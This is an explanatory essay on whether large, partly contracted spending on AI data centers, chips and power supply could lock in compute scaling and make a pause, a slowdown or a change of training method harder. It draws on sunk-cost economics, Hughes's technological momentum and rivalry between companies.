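# Sunk investment in data centers and power infrastructure as momentum behind the scaling paradigm

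## What has been committed, and why past spending can shape later choices

AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers, lenders and utilities are putting very large sums into data centers, chips and electricity supply, and have signed contracts that last years and, in some cases, decades. They are investing most of this money because they expect AI to keep improving as developers use more computing power, and customers to pay for the result. If governments or the companies wanted to pause AI development, slow it, or train AI in some other way, the money already spent might make that harder. How much harder depends on what kind of money it is, and on how much the owner of a finished data center can still save by switching it off.

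### Training, serving and scaling

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, together with the calculations that use them to turn a question into an answer. To train a model, a computer runs it on enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for users. Each question requires new calculation, so the cost of serving rises with use, whereas the developer pays for training before the model has earned anything.

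Capabilities R&D and serving, which means running models for users, both take computing capacity, or compute. Capabilities R&D uses it to make more capable models, through training runs and the experiments that precede them. The scaling paradigm is the practice of improving AI mainly by using more compute to train and run models, with broadly the same methods. *The cost of compute*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, puts the cost of running OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, at about six times that of the company's GPT-4o. McKinsey expects serving to take up more data center capacity than training by 2030. That balance matters for any pause, because a halt to capabilities R&D could leave serving untouched.

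### The physical layers and who pays for them

The build-out has four main physical layers. The most expensive is chips, which are processors mounted in racks with their memory and networking. Buildings house the racks, cooling and backup power. Grid connections (substations, transformers and lines) join the site to the electricity network, and power plants supply the electricity. McKinsey assigns about 60% of investment in AI data centers to chips and computing hardware, 25% to power generation, transmission, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% to land, materials and site work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a similar split. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's management as saying that about 65% of technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centers.

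Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own and run very large cloud data centers. They buy most of the chips and pay for many of the buildings, and many AI developers rent compute from them. Utilities and power producers build power plants and lines and recover the cost from customers over decades.

Outside investors are funding more of the spending than they did a year ago, because the hyperscalers' own cash covers less of it. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald finds that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings, which also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, expects all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until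 2029. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) summarizes S&P's research, which describes growing use of debt, new shares, leases and joint ventures. Meta, for instance, is paying only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease.

### How large the build-out is

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. In October 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that capital expenditure by nine cloud companies would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Five months earlier, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion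 Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had forecast about $830 billion for the same companies in 2026. The growth rates in both forecasts imply that the companies spent roughly $465 billion in 2025, so the whole $127 billion increase comes from faster expected growth in 2026.

Some of that extra spending buys no additional hardware. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* reports that TrendForce attributes the higher outlook to costlier servers, component shortages (especially of memory) and advance payments that some suppliers ask for. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow by more than 90% in 2027 and shipments by almost 36%. Revenue per shipment would therefore rise by about 40%, although the newer systems pack more computing into each rack.

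Dell'Oro, another research firm, has a similar estimate from a wider count. It raised its outlook for worldwide data center capital spending in 2026 to more than $1 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), published in June. That figure includes smaller cloud companies, telecoms operators and data centers unrelated to AI. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by a group of hyperscalers rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast in that series is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and roughly the same each year to 2030. Forecasters therefore already expect yearly spending to stop growing soon, even without a pause or regulation, though a flat trillion a year would still add a great deal of capacity.

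All of these totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon invested $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion.

### Money spent, money owed and money planned

Headlines about the build-out mix what companies have spent, what they owe under contract, and what they say they will spend. Fitzgerald tracks spending and official guidance for four companies each quarter. Bloomberg made the fullest count of what companies owe under contract, using company filings, in late October 2026, and *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes it.

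| Kind of money | Amount | Companies and date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Over $515 billion | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, January to September 2026 | Capital expenditure of the whole company | Fitzgerald |
| Owed under contract | Over $3 trillion | The same four and Oracle, October 2026 | Leases that have not begun ($1.3 trillion); orders for equipment, buildings, energy and other items ($1.9 trillion) | Stanciuc |
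| Planned | $720–740 billion | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, full year 2026 | Company guidance as of October 2026, including what they have already spent | Fitzgerald |

The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice. An order Meta signs this year counts as money owed now and again as capital expenditure when the supplier delivers.

Of the three, the $3 trillion needs the most care. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, found that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon used three different methods to report their commitments at 30 September 2026. Where price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum its multi-year contracts allow, while Amazon counts the minimum and leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Meta's main figure covers only what it cannot cancel. The total therefore overstates some commitments and understates others. It also includes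 items unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and the content licences that Alphabet and Amazon buy. It omits existing debt and leases already running, and its figures for Microsoft's orders date from June, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out. Growth is also hard to measure, because a similar count in July, which came to $2.4 trillion, left out Oracle. The order of magnitude still holds despite these problems, since the five companies have signed commitments worth several times what the largest four will invest in the whole of 2026.

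Plans are much less binding, because no contract holds a company to its guidance. The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 was a little over $640 billion in January, rose to $720–745 billion by July and fell slightly in October, when Microsoft cut $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But part of any plan consists of orders the company has already signed. By Sean's reading, Alphabet has $213 billion of purchase commitments due within twelve months, which is more than its entire capital budget for 2026, though the commitments also cover energy and content. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast more capable AI is developed, without necessarily stopping it.

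### What a later decision can still change

Economists sort costs by whether a decision can still affect them. A sunk cost is one that a company has already incurred and cannot recover. An avoidable cost stops if the activity stops, as most of a data center's electricity bill does. A committed cost is a future payment that a company owes under contract and can escape only by termination, renegotiation, resale or default.

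Past spending is sunk only to the extent that a company can't recover it. If a company pays $100 for chips and could resell them for $60, $40 is sunk. Money owed is a committed cost, and how much of it the company could avoid depends on the terms of the contract. Planned spending is avoidable until the company signs a contract.

Past investment can affect a firm's later choices even when its managers follow the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs, which no decision can recover. The cost of construction counts against a project before the money is spent but not afterwards, so ignoring it changes the decision.

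Take a data center that brings in revenue *R* each year. Let *c* be its yearly running cost: electricity, staff, repairs. Let *K* be its yearly capital charge, the amount that, collected every year over the facility's life, pays back the construction money with the return that investors require. Before construction the firm can still avoid both costs, so it builds only if

*R* > *K* + *c*.

After construction, closing the site brings back none of the money behind *K* (assume for now that nobody will buy the equipment). Only the running cost is avoidable, and the firm keeps going as long as

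*R* > *c*.

Suppose the annual capital charge *K* is 8 and the annual running cost *c* is 4. A firm builds if it expects revenue above 12 a year, and closes if revenue falls below 4. At a revenue of 7, no firm would build the facility, because it would lose 5 a year. A firm that already owns it loses 5 a year by running it but 8 a year by closing it, since running it leaves 3 to put toward the capital charge. So the firm keeps it open. Bankruptcy does not change this, because lenders who seize the building also do better by keeping it running.

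Firms neither build nor close in the band from *c* to *K* + *c*, which has a width of *K*. Assets that cost a lot to build and little to run are the least likely to be shut down. Three changes bring the example closer to the actual build-out.

The option to sell or convert the site narrows the band. If that option is worth *S* a year, the present use has to earn more than *c* + *S* to continue. With *S* = 4, that threshold rises from 4 to 8, so the owner sells or converts the facility earning 7.

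Contracts can lower the bottom of the band. Suppose 1 of the 4 in running costs is a minimum payment under a take-or-pay contract, which the buyer owes whether or not it uses what it ordered. Closing the site then saves only 3, so the owner keeps it open until revenue falls below 3.

Unfinished projects fall in between. If a firm has already spent, or cannot avoid paying, a share *s* of the capital, it completes the project when *R* exceeds (1 − *s*)*K* + *c*. With expected revenue of 7, it abandons the project if the share is below five-eighths and finishes it if the share is higher. Signed orders can therefore affect the decision before construction starts, because they raise *s*.

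The same numbers can illustrate lock-in, in which a choice persists despite a better alternative because switching costs too much. Suppose the site, which has a single grid connection, could instead hold a new type of facility that earns 14 a year and costs 12 in all. A firm starting from nothing would choose the new type, which makes 2 a year, over the old one, which loses 5. But a firm that already owns the old one would keep it, because it earns 3 a year over running costs, more than the 2 the firm would make by switching.

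A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value before the end of its planned life because demand, technology or rules have changed. The facility earning 7 is stranded because it returns 3 a year on capital that needed to return 8. It is still fully in use, so investors can take heavy losses on data centers even when no chips are idle.

The asymmetry keeps existing machines running but gives nobody a reason to order more, because expected revenue still has to exceed 12 to justify the next facility, or the next generation of chips when the present ones wear out. If expected revenue settled inside the band, the hyperscalers would leave everything switched on but stop the expansion that scaling depends on. The inequalities also hold for any paying use, so they give an owner no reason to prefer training new models over serving old ones.

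### Uncertainty widens the band

The example treats revenue as known and constant. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, instead models the price a firm receives as a random walk, which moves up or down unpredictably from its current level. An idle firm then holds something like a financial option to enter the market, which it can use now or keep for later, and an active firm holds a similar option to leave.

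Building or closing a facility uses up the option to wait, which has value. A firm that builds as soon as revenue passes 12 may see revenue fall the next year, after the capital is spent, so it waits until revenue is some way above 12. A firm that closes as soon as revenue dips under 4 may see revenue recover and have to pay the entry cost again, so it accepts operating losses for a while. Dixit proved that the trigger for entry lies above the variable cost plus interest on the entry cost, and that the trigger for exit lies below the variable cost minus interest on the exit cost. In his numerical solutions, the gap between the triggers was significant even when sunk costs were small. Economists call the result hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. Firms build facilities during a period of high revenue, and the facilities remain when revenue returns to its old level. Dixit (1992),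 in *Investment and Hysteresis*, compared this with how firms actually behave, which includes staying in business through long periods of operating losses.

Uncertainty about AI is large. McKinsey's scenarios for investment in AI data centers by 2030 range from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion, and in dozens of interviews it found chief executives reluctant to invest at the maximum level because they could not foresee demand. Their reluctance fits Dixit's model, which predicts that companies will wait under such uncertainty. But the largest cloud companies have doubled their spending in a year. Either they expect revenue far above the threshold, or they think delay carries a risk that the model omits, such as falling behind a rival.

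The model implies that owners' response to a pause depends on how long they expect it to last. Owners who expect it to end have a reason to keep sites open through losses they would not accept if they thought it was permanent.

### A pause, a slowdown and a change of method

The commitments may have quite different effects on a pause, a slowdown and a change in how developers train AI, so each needs separate analysis.

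A pause is a halt to the development of more capable models, whether or not existing models keep running. Its effect on a data center depends on how much of the revenue *R* comes from new models. If serving existing models earns more than the running cost, the site stays open and its financiers bear the loss.

A slowdown mainly affects facilities that have not been built yet. Its effect depends on how much of the next few years' construction the companies have already committed to, and on what terms they could get out of those commitments.

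A new training method might require as much compute as the current one, much less, or a different kind. Existing commitments hinder the change only to the extent that current chips, buildings and power supplies would lose value under the new method. Estimating that loss first requires an engineering assessment of how well the new method could use them.

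## The case that the build-out locks in scaling

A firm that compares revenue with avoidable cost will keep a finished data center running, but that comparison is no reason to build another. People who believe that the build-out locks in scaling make the stronger claim that large investments also create pressure to keep expanding in the same direction, because companies, careers, savings and public policy come to depend on the expansion. Much of their reasoning draws on the history of electricity supply.

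### Hughes on the momentum of electric power

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes traced how electricity spread through the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. He studied it as a system that included organizations such as utilities, banks and engineering schools as well as machines. He argued that such a system acquires technological momentum, meaning that it becomes harder to redirect as assets, organizations and interests gather around it. In the definition by Hughes that Hirsh (2013) cites in *Fifteen Years Later*, a system's machines, organizations and attitudes together form a mass, which tends to keep growing at a steady rate and along the same path.

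*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) lists what made up the electric power system's mass: engineers who had learned specialized ways of solving problems, manufacturers who had built factories for the system's particular machines, and banks and investors whose fortunes depended on the equipment. All of them stood to lose if the system changed course.

Hughes rejected technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. His main evidence was a comparison of three cities. Chicago and Berlin each built a few large power stations, while London built many small ones, although engineers in all three could draw on the same inventions. Hughes traced the difference to municipal boundaries and the interests of large potential customers. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage,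 he said that the British valued local government and for many years protected it by rejecting systems that crossed its borders. London's fragmented supply held back its industry, while Chicago's output grew rapidly.

Social constructivists hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Hughes helped to establish that school. As The New Atlantis (2015) recounts, he joined Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch in urging colleagues to study how society and invention shape each other. But in a 1994 essay, *Technological Momentum*, he argued that constructivism best describes young systems, while determinism best describes mature ones. Councils, investors and customers can shape a small system, but as it grows, it comes to influence them more than they influence it.

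If Hughes was right, redirecting AI is easier now than it will be later. An alternative can disappear while the dominant system grows. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's theory, gives the example of the American car. After the country built remote suburbs and dismantled its public transport, the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served no longer existed, so going back was impractical.

### What can redirect a mature system

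Hughes thought momentum could be disrupted. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, note his view that this takes a massive contingency, such as a war. His 1994 essay describes a less drastic route, in which several parts of a system come under pressure at once. After the oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices, American drivers turned to small imported cars. Environmentalists won laws on pollution and fuel economy that the carmakers had opposed, and the carmakers' engineers then designed cleaner and smaller vehicles.

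American electric utilities later lost much of their momentum too. By Hirsh's account, the trouble began in the late 1960s, when generating equipment stopped improving and utilities could no longer rely on it to lower the cost of power. The 1973 energy crisis then raised their fuel costs. They raised prices, customers cut back, and consumption grew by only about 2% a year over the next four decades. State regulators, who had readily approved new power plants, began to demand energy efficiency instead. A 1978 federal law encouraged independent producers, which often matched the utilities' costs and so undermined the case for monopoly. By October 2000, 23 states had passed laws that let customers choose their supplier.

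Consumption still rose in most of those years, so the power stations kept running even as the utilities lost their rapid growth and their managers lost much of their control. This decline started with a technical failure, which suggests by analogy that scaling would be easiest to redirect if larger models stopped getting better. A government that wanted to slow AI while scaling still worked would lack the opportunity that regulators had in the 1970s.

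### Unruh's carbon lock-in

The metaphor of momentum doesn't specify what keeps a system moving. Gregory Unruh, a scholar of energy and environmental policy, gave a more explicit account in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000). He argued that industrial economies keep burning fossil fuels, even where cleaner technologies appear to have environmental and economic advantages, because fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them have developed together. He called this combination a techno-institutional complex.

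Electricity was his main example. Regulators allow utilities a return on their investment, so utilities build more capacity. Larger plants make power cheaper and more widely available, and households and factories buy equipment that runs on it. Demand rises, and regulators, who must secure supply, approve more capacity. Universities train engineers for the industry, and unions and trade associations form around it.

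Each participant in this loop responds sensibly to the others, and none has to make a mistake or act in bad faith. A newcomer with a better technology still has to overcome the incumbent's plants, trained workforce and rules at the same time. Unruh regarded this condition as persistent but not permanent.

AI companies lack one part of the loop in Unruh's theory, because they don't earn a regulated return on their data centers. They bear the risk of those investments themselves or pass it to lenders and landlords. Many of the utilities that supply them do earn a regulated return, so the theory fits the power plants and power lines better than the chips.

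### AI as a system and as infrastructure

Economists often class AI as a general purpose technology, a single invention, like the electric dynamo, that many industries adopt. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) reject the label because AI works only as a combination of algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem environment, each with its own markets, regulations and pace of development. They conclude that AI more closely resembles a large technical system, the category that grew out of Hughes's work. They list the high cost of setting up the system and the concentrated market power of AI producers among the forces pushing AI towards becoming an infrastructure like the internet.

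In 2021 they thought the system was still forming, which on Hughes's theory meant it could still be redirected. If scaling is locked in today, then AI has matured in about five years, whereas Hughes's study of electricity covered fifty. The growth in spending since 2021 supports that reading, but Hughes also counted professions, laws and habits as components of a system, and these usually take longer to form.

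Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, focus on the people who use AI. They argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, because people build other services on it and notice it mainly when it breaks. When Facebook, which uses AI to select and moderate what people see, went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not operate. They compare the danger of depending on AI to that of depending on coal plants, which are expensive to build and cheap to run, and want society to examine AI's environmental impact before it becomes dependent. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) take up this argument in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, and recommend that governments require an assessment of systemic risks before any major expansion of AI infrastructure.

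Robbins and van Wynsberghe do not measure how hard it would be to switch away from AI. The dependence they describe would make it very hard to switch AI off, but it does much less to prevent a pause in developing new models. A bank that relies on a model to detect fraud needs to keep that model running. It may also need to retrain the model occasionally, since, as they point out, many AI systems failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because people's behavior had changed. But the bank can manage without a more capable model.

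The lock-in view therefore needs mechanisms that connect existing assets to further scaling, and its supporters can draw on four.

### Fixed payments that require revenue

Interest, rent and minimum payments fall due whether or not customers turn up. If a facility has fixed charges of *F* a year, sells *q* units and spends *v* on running each one, its average cost per unit is

*F*/*q* + *v*.

Suppose a data center has fixed charges of $80 million a year and each hour of compute costs 50 cents to run. At 40 million hours a year, the average cost is $2.50 an hour. At 80 million hours, it falls to $1.50. The owner of a half-empty facility therefore has a strong reason to fill it, even if that means charging less.

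*The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's book *American Genesis*, describes how Samuel Insull built Chicago's electricity supply on this principle. Insull understood that he spent more on equipment than on labor, so he kept cutting prices to increase sales and spread the interest charges over as many kilowatt hours as possible. His large steam turbines needed a bigger territory than the engines they replaced, so he used his political influence to enlarge the company's franchise, and he called for state regulation, which let him expand beyond the city. Profits and growth let his companies borrow at lower interest rates, which lowered the cost of power again.

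Data centers have a similar cost structure, and nobody can store an unused hour of compute. Owners will lower prices and look for new uses until the machines are busy. Customers then build products that depend on cheap compute. When their demand peaks, owners need more capacity and take on more fixed payments to get it.

These payments create a need for more capable models only if existing models cannot earn enough. Supporters of the lock-in view believe existing models cannot, because investors financed the build-out on forecasts that assume continued progress. If progress stopped, the payments would still be due, but part of the expected income would be missing.

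Fixed debt payments that push a company to grow while revenue is rising can also end its expansion, and even ruin it, when revenue falls. Before the Great Depression, Insull had found financing always available and markets insatiable, but his holding companies began to collapse during it.

### Owners who defend the value of their assets

A firm that faces an unfavorable rule can put its money elsewhere if it hasn't yet invested, but afterwards it has to fight the rule or take the loss. If a rule would cut the value of its assets by $10 billion, the firm could rationally spend up to that amount to prevent it.

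Hughes first used the term momentum in a 1969 article about such a case, which Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* (2018) retells. The German chemical concern I.G. Farben had equipment and staff for extracting nitrogen from the air, a process that needs extreme pressure and temperature. To keep using them, it set out to make gasoline from coal. The work was difficult and costly, and just as the firm finished, new oil discoveries and the worldwide depression pushed gasoline prices so low that the synthetic product could not compete. To protect its investment, I.G. Farben then lobbied the new National Socialist government for high tariffs on imported gasoline.

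The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI firms are positioning themselves to be too big to fail. In its account, the companies chose scale when they could have developed AI differently, then invested so much that the stock market came to depend on the result. Seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a failure would hurt savers who had never chosen to invest in AI. That exposure gives governments a reason to help with public money, permits and energy. The public then pays for the infrastructure for years, through taxes and electricity bills, and the dominance of the largest firms becomes harder to undo.

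AI Now cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that a better path existed. R1 matched leading American models with far less compute. AI Now says the dominant firms committed further to scale anyway, with OpenAI announcing Stargate, a data center venture with an initial $100 billion, within weeks. But OpenAI announced Stargate one day after R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response. R1 was also a large model that ran on the same kind of chips, so it made the scaling paradigm more efficient without departing from it. The companies have since spent much more. That might be because of lock-in, or because cheaper AI attracts more use, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted at the time. To tell which, one would need to find a better method that companies passed up because switching would cost too much.

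A government rescue might not keep a company scaling, because the government could require it to change how it develops AI as a condition of the rescue. The United States attached conditions when it rescued its carmakers in 2009.

### Research that follows the available hardware

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, published *The Hardware Lottery* in 2020. She wrote that a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

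Her main example is the deep neural network, the method behind today's AI models. Researchers had worked out its essential parts by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations largely one after another and ran such networks too slowly for anyone to see what they could do. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do many calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for other work. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

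A dominant method is more likely to stay dominant because chip makers design their next products for the calculations that their largest customers run. Methods built on those calculations then become faster and cheaper, so they do better in comparisons, and researchers and funders choose them. Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as the current one, but today's chips carry out its calculations at a fifth of the speed. It will take two and a half times as long to train, and most researchers will conclude that it doesn't work very well. Hooker warned that specialized chips make it increasingly costly to pursue research ideas outside the mainstream.

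Hughes told American Heritage that large corporations tend to manage technologies with high momentum, and that many of their inventors make only small adjustments to an established direction. Industry often rejects more radical inventions because they do not fit the existing business. He also described a corporation that encouraged a friend of his, a major inventor, to leave, and paid for the friend's own workshop so that the firm's momentum would not hold the work back.

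Deep learning itself was once held back by unsuitable hardware, and it overcame this with the help of chips that manufacturers had made for another purpose. A new method might be as lucky, but its supporters could hardly plan on it. The more closely chip makers fit their products to current models, the less likely those products are to suit a very different method.

### Decision-makers who do not want to admit a loss

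All of the effects described so far can occur even when people calculate correctly. Escalation, by contrast, means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested for the sunk cost effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They randomly assigned the first sixty people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theater to pay either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The season had ten plays. Over the first five, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Buyers learned of the discount only after they had decided to buy, so greater enthusiasm among those who paid more cannot explain the gap. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

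Another of their experiments comes closer to an investment decision. Participants imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last of the research money on finishing the plane. When Arkes and Blumer asked a second group about spending $1 million on the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier investment, only 10 of 60 agreed.

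The results show that past spending can influence people's decisions even when it doesn't affect what they will gain. Whether it influences AI companies is less certain. The theater experiment involved a few dollars and its effect wore off within months, and the airline executives were hypothetical. Real executives answer to boards and lenders, who may stop a failing project sooner. But executives also have more at stake than a theatergoer, because investors and employees will judge them by how the project turns out.

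Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon replied to this line of research in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), arguing that taking sunk costs into account is often rational, for three kinds of reason. Past spending can carry information, for instance about how close a project is to success. It can affect reputation, since a manager who abandons a project reveals that starting it was a mistake, while one known for finishing things attracts partners. It also leaves less money and time for starting on an alternative. None of these reasons obviously explains why people who by chance had paid more for tickets went to more plays, but all of them could apply to a company halfway through building a large data center.

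Their reply barely changes the prediction, since decision-makers persist either way, but it does change what would make them stop. New managers or an outside review could correct a bias, but if persistence is a reasonable response to incentives, new managers would do the same and only changing the incentives would help. The argument from information can also support quitting early, since a company that has spent heavily and learned that returns are poor has good reason to stop.

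### What each mechanism does to a pause, a slowdown and a change of method

The strongest pressures against a pause are fixed payments and owners' desire to protect the value of their assets. A pause would remove growth that lenders and shareholders had counted on, and it would lower the value of compute reserved for training. Their resistance would depend largely on whether revenue from serving existing models could cover the payments. Escalation of commitment matters most if the pause is voluntary, because executives who promised that scaling would pay off would have to reverse themselves in public. If a government imposed the pause on every company, none of them would have to admit a mistake. The hardware lottery matters little here because a pause doesn't require a new kind of chip.

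A slowdown could benefit companies with finished data centers, because less new capacity would support the price of the compute they already have. It would hurt chip makers, builders and the utilities that expect to supply new sites, since they earn their money from further construction. Fixed payments therefore give a company a reason to resist a slowdown mainly when it has borrowed on the assumption that it will keep growing. Escalation would appear in half-built projects, whose managers face much the same choice as the people in the airplane experiment.

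The hardware lottery is the strongest of the four against a change of method, and it takes effect earliest. It can keep a better method from ever showing promise, so that nobody has to oppose that method. Once a method is known to work, owners with fixed payments to make have a reason to adopt it if their machines can run it, since cheaper results could bring in more work. Owners who would need different machines face the kind of loss that led I.G. Farben to ask for tariffs.

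## The case that expected returns and rivalry matter more than sunk spending

All four mechanisms depend on money that companies have already spent or promised to spend, but many executives and investors explain the build-out without them. They say companies build because they expect AI to make a great deal of money and fear that a rival will get there first. If they are right, companies would race much as they do now even if nobody had built a data center yet, and releasing them from past commitments would do little to slow them.

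### What companies without data centers do

A new AI developer has no sunk investment, so it faces the full cost of compute, *K* + *c*, whether it builds a data center or rents one at a price that recovers the construction cost. If past spending were the main reason for scaling, new firms would mostly stay out.

Many companies have entered the field. Reflection, an AI startup, agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. In July it signed a second deal, worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of systems from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, partly to train frontier models. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking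 Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, estimate that next-generation AI data centers cost $15–20 million per megawatt. At that price, building one gigawatt of capacity costs $15–20 billion, excluding chips.

Investors have also backed much younger companies. Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion in November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading engineers, co-founded Discovery Loop in August. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that the company has raised $1.2 billion and that its 43 people already run experiments at the scale of much larger organizations.

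Some firms that reject the usual methods still want the same hardware. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, plans to build systems that learn by trial and error. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as "anti-LLM", or opposed to the large language models behind today's chatbots, but the company has chosen to rent Nvidia chips from Google. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to train large models with less data. Its co-founder Asher Spector, quoted in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026), expects demand for AI to outrun the supply of chips and data. He says that with so much money going into infrastructure, a 10% gain in performance from every chip would be worth a great deal. In this case, the build-out has made research into using less compute more attractive to investors.

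These firms show that a company will scale without any data centers of its own to protect. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if nobody had spent anything, because they rely on what others have already built. SpaceX develops its own models too, and an owner with spare compute gains from any rent above the running cost, so past building may have made entry cheaper. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines, Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes, all potential customers for its chips. The new firms are also small. Rojas cites a count of more than 40 research-first AI labs that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024, which is less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend in a month combined.

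People who believe in momentum can accept all of this evidence and reply that past spending raises expected returns. It creates customers who have built products on AI, suppliers with factories to fill, and engineers who know how to train large models. Suppose a new facility would earn 11 a year in a market where no one had built before, too little to cover its full cost of 12, but existing customers raise that to 13. A company that ignores sunk costs will now build because of what others built before. Amazon's cloud business, for example, had $244 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier, according to CoStar. But any successful industry gains customers and skills as it grows, and these amount to lock-in only if a better way of building AI could not use them.

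### Fear of falling behind

The standard statement of the rivalry argument comes from Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who told investors that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". *AI Capex Arms Race* dates the remark to July 2024. Executives have since repeated the point with larger sums at stake. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. He reasoned that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, Meta would be out of position on the most important new technology (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, defended the company's spending by saying "By the time you need it, it's too late"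 (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

Zuckerberg's argument can be written as a bet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence comes early, and that building early wastes $200 billion if it comes late. Building early is then worthwhile if being caught unprepared would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, because a 10% chance of losing $1.8 trillion has the same expected cost as a 90% chance of wasting $200 billion. The potential loss has to be very large, but the calculation doesn't depend on anything Meta has already spent.

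Such statements are poor evidence against escalation, since no executive would tell shareholders that the company was building to justify what it had already built. Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan to as much as $205 billion in July, its shares fell more than 6% the next day, and Porat still promised a significant increase for 2027. This conduct does not settle the matter either, because a company confident of its returns would behave the same way as one that could not admit a mistake. Tencent shows that a large company can decline to match its rivals. Its quarterly capital expenditure fell in late 2025 as it put profitability first, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*, although American export controls may also have limited the chips it could buy.

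Rivalry can push companies into building even when all of them would be better off holding back. For example, two companies might each earn 5 a year from an existing business. An AI facility costs 12 a year and brings in 10 in new revenue. A company that builds alone also takes 4 a year from its rival's existing business. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
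|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 5 | 1 |
| Company builds | 7 | 3 |

Each company earns 2 more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build, even though neither has sunk any money yet, and each earns 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned if neither had built.

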